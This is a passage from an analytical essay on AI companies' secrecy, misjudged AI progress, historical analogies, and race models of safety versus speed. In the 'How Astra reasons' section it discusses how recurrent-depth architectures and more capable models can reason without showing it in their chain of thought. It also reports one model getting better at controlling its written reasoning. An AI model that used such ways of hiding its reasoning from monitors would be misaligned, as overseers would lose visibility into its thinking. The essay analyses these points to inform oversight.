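Benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on the combined benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their own work. A company can also keep all its methods secret and still lose much of its lead by selling access to its model, because competitors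 can train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation.

Open-weight developers are usually not the leader's closest rivals either. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 155.9 and 155.3 on Epoch AI's index, and Google followed two weeks later with one that scored 156.6. The uncertainty in each score is several points, which is too large to determine which model was best. All three companies hide their methods from one another. If their unreleased models were equally close, secrecy had not given any of them the six-month lead that Bostrom's example requires. But each may have needed secrecy to keep up, since publishing alone would have helped the other two and brought nothing in return.

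### What a six-month secret is worth

We can estimate the value of a secret from how quickly methods improve. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, someone whose methods are $t$ years out of date needs $g^t$ times as much as the leader. For a six-month embargo, $t$ is 0.5.

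| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a six-month secret | Months of progress equal to ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times the compute | 25 |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 15 |
| 16 times | 4 times | 10 |

The lowest rate is close to the one in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months. The range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Estimates based on recent models' benchmark scores tend to be higher. They can include gains from post-training, which a test of text prediction mostly misses, and perhaps from distillation, which isn't a better method in the same sense.

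Individual comparisons show how hard it is to separate these effects. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was trained with about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, trained with an estimated $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, had scored 150 less than six months earlier. On these figures, Moonshot almost matched GPT-5 with an eleventh of the compute, which would imply a yearly gain in training efficiency of more than 100 times. But the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, OpenAI may not have trained as efficiently as it could, and Moonshot is one of the companies accused of distillation.

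The table also assumes the leader makes every discovery, but rivals do their own research. Suppose one company is responsible for a quarter of the field's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Hiding its work for six months then withholds only a factor of $g^{0.125}$, which is about 1.15 if methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and 1.41 if they improve by a factor of 16. An outsider misses more if every leading company hides its work, which may be why a general custom of secrecy matters more than any single company's embargo.

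A rival can also make up for a missing idea with money. If a secret method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.7, a company with 1.7 times as many chips can use older methods and still match the leader. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still face most of the gap even if it learned the secret immediately. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

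A company that learns a method still needs to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can study published research and rivals' products. A new training run might take another three months, during which the leading company makes more progress. Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, and guesses that distillation makes up for part of it. Some methods, including the transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so publishing them helps big companies most.

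Secrecy about methods should therefore slow well-funded rivals more than poor ones in absolute terms, because well-funded rivals have enough chips to use what they learn. They are also the most likely to find the idea themselves. If the secret lasts only two months of a planned six, its value drops from 1.7 to about 1.2 at the slowest rate of progress, and from 4 to about 1.6 at the fastest.

### The graphite measurements

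Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, when they realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. Each split, or fission, releases neutrons that can split further atoms. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results secret. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about the possibility of using nuclear energy.

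Szilard was more successful the following year. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. At Columbia University, he and Enrico Fermi found that sufficiently pure graphite would work. Fermi wanted to publish the measurement but agreed to withhold it.

In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in 1941 and found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied on heavy water instead, and got most of it from a single plant in Norway. Commandos damaged the plant in February 1943, American bombers attacked it that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water in February 1944. Germany never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

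If Fermi had published, German physicists would have had good reason to question Bothe's result. Secrecy about a single measurement may therefore have delayed them by years, far longer than any lead OpenAI seems to have gained by hiding o1's method. But the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle realised that impurities could explain the problem, and army officials appear to have thought that purifying enough graphite would be too expensive. The German project was also short of money and political support, so we can't attribute its failure to the missing paper alone.

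German physicists also had far fewer ways to discover their mistake than AI companies have. They couldn't buy access to Fermi's reactor, hire his assistants or watch several other laboratories succeed with graphite. A hidden result is most valuable when rivals have already reached the wrong conclusion and have no reason to check it. In AI, the hidden result might be that a promising approach works, after several companies have tried and abandoned it. Once one of them releases a product that depends on it, the others know to try again.

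American physicists' silence about fission alerted a competitor to their work. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project.

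Flerov correctly inferred the existence of a secret programme from the absence of published papers alone, though he learned nothing about graphite. His letter wasn't the Soviet government's only warning, because its spies had already obtained British reports on the subject, and it is unclear how much he influenced the decision to resume nuclear research later that year.

Flerov could draw this conclusion because the journals had been full of fission research until 1940. A company's rivals can likewise notice when it suddenly stops publishing on one subject, but this is harder if it publishes very little about anything.

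## Has secrecy caused people to misjudge AI progress?

Flerov correctly guessed from the lack of published papers that the United States was working on a bomb. People who try to work out what AI companies are hiding have a worse record, and opponents of secrecy blame the companies for these mistakes. That blame is fair only if publishing the hidden information would probably have corrected the mistakes. It would have in several well-known cases, but in others people misread information that was already public.

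### Rumours about GPT-4 and Q*

In August 2021, Wired quoted Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, who had gathered from OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion. The 100 trillion figure spread widely after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, often in a picture of a small dot next to an enormous circle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "complete bullshit" in January 2023 but didn't give the real number, and OpenAI left that number out of the GPT-4 report two months later.

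SemiAnalysis published what it described as the real details that July. On its account, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, and the rumour was too high by a factor of about 55. OpenAI has never confirmed this. Even the correct total would have misled anyone who used it to estimate training compute, because GPT-4 reportedly uses only about 280 billion parameters for each token. With 13 trillion tokens of training data, the usual rule of thumb gives

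$$6 \times (280 \times 10^{9}) \times (13 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. Someone who put in all 1.8 trillion parameters would get more than six times as much. Only a fairly full description of the architecture would have settled the matter. The rumour doesn't seem to have done much harm, though, because people could judge GPT-4 for themselves once OpenAI released it.

In November 2023, news reports described an OpenAI project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which nobody outside the company could try. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman and taken him back within days. Reuters reported that, before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some people at OpenAI reportedly believed that Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI. It could solve certain mathematical problems, though only at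 the level of schoolchildren. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" and declined to explain it.

Some people concluded that OpenAI had almost built AGI and that the board had dismissed Altman because of it. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and found that it had not resulted from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Others thought school mathematics was trivial and the story was hype. But Reuters reported in July 2024 that Q* had become a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, and OpenAI released o1-preview two months later. If that account is right, the sceptics had dismissed early work on one of the most important advances of the following year.

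OpenAI could have corrected both groups by publishing test scores for the system, without explaining how it worked. The scores would have shown that it was far from AGI, and publishing them over several months would also have shown that it was improving quickly. OpenAI's paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps had come out six months before the leak, but few people connected the two.

### The supposed stall of late 2024

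A year later, many people believed that AI progress had stalled. The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* sets out the argument well. According to press reports, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and might be no better than GPT-4 at coding. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. The investor Marc Andreessen also spoke of a ceiling. The blogger added that no model had made significant progress since early 2023 on MMLU, a widely used test covering subjects from mathematics to law.

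OpenAI's later loss figures suggest that the leaks were accurate. The company released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4.5's log-perplexity was only about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, whereas GPT-4's had been about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so outsiders had worked out much of this without the figures.

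They wrongly inferred that AI as a whole had stopped improving. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, on three of the four measures it examined. The fourth, which used programming problems with a limit of five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these.

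How fast progress seemed also depended on which company people were watching. nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI and finds no similar change in Anthropic's models until late 2025. The year 2023 had also been unusually quiet. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. People who saw one model stay in first place for most of 2023 had some reason to think progress was slowing.

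Secrecy can't explain most of this error, because contrary evidence was publicly available. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024, two months before the talk of a plateau peaked. The Intrinsic Perspective discussed the model and predicted that letting models think for longer would matter "far less than people expect". o1's successors kept improving, but the blogger had reasonable grounds for the prediction. The gains had seemed limited to fields such as mathematics, and each further improvement required a much larger increase in computation.

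If OpenAI had published its loss curve in November 2024, it would probably have strengthened the mistaken belief that AI progress had stopped. Readers would have seen an almost flat line since GPT-4, with no sign of the gains from reasoning models. Capability scores were more useful. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced results for o3, the successor to o1, almost four months before releasing it. The model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2%. That made it much harder to argue that progress had stopped.

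The o3 announcement also shows why outsiders need to check such figures. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had probably used a different version of the model with more computing power. Its December announcement was right about the direction of progress but led people to expect too much of the product.

People still disagree about whether pretraining plateaued in those years. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that it never did, and thinks it only became less exciting than reinforcement learning. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees hardly any improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 supports Raschka's reading, since it was a larger model and did achieve a lower loss, but most of the other models OpenAI released in that period support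 thezvi's.

Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute. That would show whether OpenAI got poor results from large training runs or mostly trained smaller models. The difference matters for predicting future progress, because a company can fix the second problem by buying more chips. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need some information about methods as well as progress.

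### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

People misread DeepSeek's methods and cost even though the company published both. In its paper on V3, the model it later turned into R1, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

The paper appeared in late December 2024. A month later, after R1 had become popular, many people took the figure to be the total cost of building a model that rivalled OpenAI's. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

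SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history, about 90 times the published figure for V3's final training run. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek can use the same chips for many projects. But a competitor building V3 from scratch would have had to pay for chips, staff and failed experiments as well as the final run.

American secrecy may have contributed to the confusion. People compared DeepSeek's figure with the only American numbers they knew, such as Altman's remark that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, or with companies' entire budgets. Amodei wrote two days after the crash that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than V3 in his view, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He thought V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. If Anthropic had published Sonnet's training cost when it released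 the model, DeepSeek's would have looked less shocking.

But I doubt it would have prevented the crash. Investors had overlooked a plain warning in a public paper for a month. They were also reacting to real news, since a Chinese company with restricted access to chips had come close to the frontier. Later that week, Meta and Microsoft told investors they were keeping their plans for huge spending on data centres. Companies that knew what training really costs seem to have been less impressed than the market was.

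### GPT-5 and training compute

OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, if SemiAnalysis's details are right. Many people expected a similar jump for GPT-5, or at least assumed it had used more than GPT-4.5. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many users, some critics took this as evidence that scaling had stopped working.

Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 undermines that argument. If it is correct, GPT-5 was not a test of what happens when a company trains a much larger model. OpenAI's figures show a lower loss for GPT-4.5 than for the later GPT-5.2, which fits the estimate. But data and training methods also affect loss, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for any of these models.

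Anthropic says that outsiders have made a similar mistake about its models. 机器之心 quotes McCandlish as saying that people often overestimate how much compute Claude models take to train. Publishing the compute figures would have corrected both errors. Publishing capability scores would not have helped, because anyone could already test GPT-5 and the released Claude models. Outsiders drew the wrong conclusions about what would happen if companies spent more because they didn't know what it had taken to build the models.

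### How far internal models are ahead

In its 2024 essay, The Intrinsic Perspective also tried to explain why OpenAI was holding back some of its models, such as the video generator Sora. The blogger thought they almost certainly didn't work as well as the company claimed. OpenAI released Sora the following month.

Two years later, employees gave nearly the opposite reason. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Outsiders who see that a company has a model and isn't selling it can't tell from that alone whether the model is a disappointment or too dangerous to release.

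The sources were anonymous, and employees who want their company to slow down have a reason to stress how powerful its models are. But some evidence of that power was already public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Unreleased models were also responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

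Outsiders learned about Anthropic's Mythos by accident, through a data leak that Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March. In a leaked draft announcement, Anthropic described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". If Anthropic finished training it in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, the model existed for nearly six weeks before the public knew about it. Banks, hospitals and others that needed to prepare for stronger hacking tools could have used that time.

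After the leak, Anthropic became more open about the gap. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company released a new flagship in April while admitting that it had a better model. In August, it disclosed another unreleased model, Model 2, in a risk report. Staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos was over Opus 4.6, and had no plans to release it.

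How large the gap is depends on the measure:

| Comparison | Gap | In months of recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Two internal Anthropic models and public models from the same dates | 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's capability index | less than 1 |
| OpenAI's internal model and GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 0.029 in log-perplexity | about 2 |

The first comparison comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a LessWrong user redrew a graph from METR's report on Anthropic. The index in the graph was rising by about 29 points a year, so the gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between internal and public models amounts to roughly three weeks of progress. dprkay assumes that each of these internal models was a different version of the public model with the same date. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about models from an entirely new training run. Another internal model in the graph scored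 much higher, and dprkay took it to be a new member of the Mythos family.

The second comparison uses the pace that Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026. It covers only pretraining, so OpenAI's internal model could be further ahead if the company has also improved its post-training. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's internal model from November also scored well above its best public model on Anthropic's own capability index.

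These estimates are mostly shorter than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed in 2025. But when models improve this quickly, a model can be both "two months ahead" and "far more powerful." The gap may also widen. Mills reports that people inside and outside the companies have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use and offering the public only limited access through products. Outsiders would then have even less evidence, and could no longer infer much about the frontier from the date of the latest release.

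### How Astra reasons

A dispute about GPT-6 Astra concerns how the model works rather than how capable it is. Mint mentions reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth". An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth passes its internal state through some of the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Jonas Geiping and colleagues published an experimental model in 2025 that has eight layers. When it repeats four of them 32 times, its internal state passes through the equivalent of 132 layers.

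Recurrent depth would weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, and OpenAI said that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model. But this doesn't confirm that Astra uses recurrent depth. Mint says only that it reportedly does.

A company could also lose some ability to monitor a model without changing its architecture. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says Kaplan acknowledged that better pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without showing it in their written chain of thought. He also said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there when asked.

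The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If recurrent depth causes the problem, developers could agree not to use it, or to limit the number of repetitions. If any sufficiently capable model would have the problem, such an agreement would achieve little. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by describing the architecture in general terms, perhaps in a sentence or two. The reports may be true, so we can't yet call them a misjudgement.

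### Would disclosure have prevented these mistakes?

| What people believed | Would publishing methods have helped? | Would publishing progress have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters | Yes | Only by making its size seem less important |
| Q* was almost AGI, or was nothing | Probably | Yes |
| AI progress stalled in 2024 | A little | Yes for capability scores, no for loss |
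| DeepSeek built R1 for under $6 million | It had, though American cost figures might have helped | No |
| GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5 | Yes | No |
| Models stay unreleased because they disappoint | No | Yes |

Three of these mistakes were about size, cost or compute, which people cared about mainly as clues to something else. They discussed GPT-4's parameter count because they wanted to know how powerful it would be, and DeepSeek's costs because they wanted to know who could afford to compete. Better information about progress would have made some of these clues less important, but investors couldn't have learned from it how much money a follower needs.

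Forecasters have also badly misjudged results on public tests, where secrecy played a smaller role. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022, but Google's Minerva scored 50%. On MMLU, they expected 57%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

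Google announced Minerva at the end of the forecasting period, so the forecasters couldn't have known about it. But a hidden model isn't the main reason they were wrong, because nobody had come close to that result in August 2021. Progress had been slow, and they expected it to stay slow. Researchers then trained larger models on more mathematical text and found that models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning.

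The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022, asking specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, about several AI milestones. For the four that had been resolved by 2025, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

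Secrecy may have made these forecasts somewhat worse. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still going on. The forecasters were guessing future scores on MMLU without knowing about a model that would score 86%. Had OpenAI published that result at once, the forecasters would surely have changed their answers on MMLU, but it would have helped them much less in forecasting the Olympiad three years later.

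Even a company's own researchers can't reliably predict what a better model will be able to do. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, on OpenAI's loss curve: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Disclosure can reveal what already exists, which reduces surprise about the next few months but leaves most of the uncertainty about the next few years.

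### The missile gap

Mistakes about AI progress make a race worse only if somebody acts on them. The best-documented case of a mistake about a rival's progress making a race worse comes from the Cold War. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A year after the test, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962.

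American analysts had little direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had built, so they estimated how many it could build. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made their task harder by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would receive much of the money for any response, tended to give the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones.

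The United States expanded its missile programmes and arranged to station medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap was real, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he couldn't cite them publicly without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. Soon after taking office, he sped up production of Polaris missiles for submarines and Minuteman missiles for underground silos.

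By then, satellites had begun to provide better evidence. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. In June 1961, intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. They cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 that September. The Soviet Union probably had about four operational launchers, far fewer than the United States.

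The correction didn't undo the build-up. The Kennedy administration eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, even though the gap that had helped to justify the programme did not exist. By 1961, companies had contracts, the armed forces had plans, and politicians had made promises. If the same happens with AI, correcting a mistake after companies have ordered chips and built data centres may not slow them down. But the missile build-up also had causes besides hidden Soviet weakness. Sputnik had alarmed the public, and some officials wanted a large missile force whatever the Soviet Union did.

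The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. Satellites could count launchers without Soviet permission. They can photograph a data centre and help analysts estimate its electricity use, but they can't show what the models inside can do. But AI companies sell their products and release new ones every few months, so they can't bluff about their abilities for as long as Khrushchev did.

American officials also overestimated their rival, whereas people who misjudge AI have often underestimated it. A government that believes progress has stalled is likely to delay regulation rather than join a race. Critics of secrecy are right to worry about both errors, but the missile gap is an example only of overestimation.

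The largest gap in the evidence is about what companies believe. Investors misread DeepSeek and forecasters expected slower progress, but none of the episodes shows a leading developer speeding up because it had overestimated a rival's hidden model. In the best-known example of one company hurrying to catch up with another, Google's "code red" of December 2022, managers moved staff onto new AI products in response to ChatGPT, which anyone could use.

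## Does knowing a rival's position make a race more dangerous?

There is no clear historical case of an AI company overreacting to a rival's hidden model, so researchers have studied the question with mathematical models and, more recently, an experiment. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model, which is behind Bostrom's worry about announcements. The paper concludes that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. In a later, more general model, this depends on how much luck the race involves.

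### A race with one decision

In Armstrong's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its talent, money and other resources and ranges from 0 to a maximum $\mu$. Each team also chooses a safety level, once, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose safety level $s$, its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

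A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, $1-e$ if a rival builds one, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The variable $e$ is the "enmity" between the teams. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care which team builds a safe AI, and when $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, safety work always slows a company down. This assumption is often realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But some safety work also improves the product, because customers want AI systems that follow instructions.

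Armstrong and colleagues worked out what teams would do under three conditions:

- **No information:** no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.
- **Private information:** each team knows only its own capability.
- **Public information:** every team knows every team's capability.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability was close to reality, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The assumption is less realistic now that companies can forecast some of their results, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's log-perplexity. The choice between private and public information is closer to the one AI companies face today.

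### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams and both capabilities are public. The leader is ahead by $d$, which here means the gap in capability rather than the months of lead a company loses by publishing. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below $s-d$. Just below that level, the follower would win and its expected payoff would be about $s-d$. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is $(1-e)s$. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

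$$(1-e)s \geq s-d, \quad\text{or}\quad s \leq \frac{d}{e}.$$

Safety can't be higher than 1, so the most the leader can afford is

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{e}\right).$$

This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With an enmity of 0.8, it produces these results:

| Leader's advantage | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff from overtaking | Follower's payoff from letting the leader win |
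|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. Its payoff would be about 0.3, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. The leader would then have to cut its own safety slightly to retake the lead, and the follower would cut again. This would continue until the leader's safety level fell to 0.25, where the follower would no longer gain by overtaking.

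The result supports Bostrom's argument for protecting a large lead. But it also shows that a leader with a large, visible lead can be quite safe, because its rival can see that catching up would take too much risk.

### Why more information can raise the risk

With private information, a team has to choose its safety level without knowing how close its rival is. For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability $c$ chooses

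$$\min\left(1, \frac{c}{1+e}\right).$$

With an enmity of 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5, regardless of its rival's capability. If both capabilities became public, the same team would cut its safety level to 0.25 against a rival at 0.7, but raise it to 0.75 against a rival at 0.3. So publishing capabilities makes some races safer and others more dangerous. The average effect depends on how often rivals are close in capability and how much the leader changes its safety level in response.

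The table below applies Armstrong's formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.8. At a higher $\mu$, differences in capability matter more and cutting corners gives less of an advantage.

| Maximum capability ($\mu$) | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 12% | 24% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing, because each expects an even chance of winning and doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. But public information is slightly safer than private information when $\mu$ is 1, and riskier only when $\mu$ is above about 1.5. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore overgeneralizes when it says in its abstract that danger increases with what teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the text that public information can be safer when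 both enmity and $\mu$ are low.

Public information makes the race more dangerous at high values of $\mu$ partly because safety can't go above 1. A very capable team that doesn't know its rival's capability will usually choose complete or nearly complete safety. It therefore has little room to become safer if it learns that the rival is far behind, but it may cut safety sharply if it learns that the rival is close.

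Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference by how dangerous races arise. With private information, a team takes large risks only if its own capability is low, and such a team wins only if its rival is weak too. With public information, even two very capable teams take large risks if their capabilities are close. As $\mu$ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. Doubling $\mu$ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk by three quarters with private information, but only by about half with public information.

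The risk also depends on the number of teams. With five teams instead of two and a $\mu$ of 2, it is about 60% whether or not teams know their rivals' positions, so hiding positions would achieve almost nothing. Having fewer competitors would reduce the risk a great deal.

Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and $\mu$ are low, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for agreements. They more confidently recommend reducing enmity, which lowers the risk under every condition. Teams could do this by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects.

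Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied another way to reduce enmity, in which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits. The winner then gains less and the losers lose less. If $\tau$ is the share that the winner donates and $w$ is how bad a team considers the donation compared with a disaster, the promise multiplies enmity by

$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}.$$

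If the winner donates half and $w$ is 0.4, an enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.5. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 can then adopt a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.25, and one with an advantage of 0.6 can adopt complete safety. When $\mu$ is 1, this reduces the average risk with public information from 59% to 42%. At the original level of enmity, choosing between private and public information changes the risk by only four percentage points.

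### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is only slightly ahead. This makes close races especially dangerous, because the smallest cut in safety can decide the outcome. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this rule to allow for luck. They studied two states competing to develop a dangerous technology and kept the rest of Armstrong's basic set-up. If the states' scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state wins with probability

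$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m(k_1-k_2)\right)}.$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive the race is. If $m$ is 0, the winner is random. As $m$ increases, the result gets closer to Armstrong's rule. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when $m$ is 1, 77% when $m$ is 6 and 98% when $m$ is 20.

When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut back sharply on safety. Suppose $m$ is 6. If the states have equal scores, one that reduces its safety level by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. If it is ahead by 0.6, the same cut raises its chance only from about 97% to 98.5%, and if it is behind by 0.6, it gains about two percentage points. With a gap that wide, neither state has much reason to accept a greater risk of disaster for so small a gain.

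Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with a $\mu$ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier when $m$ exceeds 6.

They reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues because their model lets luck affect who wins. With private information, a weak state suspects that it is behind and cuts corners on safety to have a chance. In Armstrong's model, this does no harm if the rival is strong, because the weak state loses. With luck involved, the weak state sometimes wins and uses its unsafe technology. Public information can prevent this by showing the weak state that it is too far behind for cutting corners to help much.

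Luck also makes close races less dangerous. If a small lead no longer guarantees victory, each state gains less by reducing its safety level. States that can see they are close therefore become more careful quite quickly as $m$ falls, while those that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly.

The threshold of 6 would change with different values of $\mu$ and enmity. With the values used here, Armstrong's formulas already give nearly the same risk, about 49%, for private and public information. The more robust finding is that the case for hiding capabilities weakens as luck becomes more important.

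*Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) provides some independent support for the idea that laggards try less hard when they know their position. It models a research contest between a leader who has already made one of two breakthroughs and a chaser who has made none. The organiser can announce the chaser's first breakthrough immediately or reveal only the final result. The chaser never gives up earlier when progress is hidden, and may keep going for longer. The model doesn't include safety, so it can't show whether the extra effort would be dangerous.

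### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The race to build intercontinental missiles: high risk |
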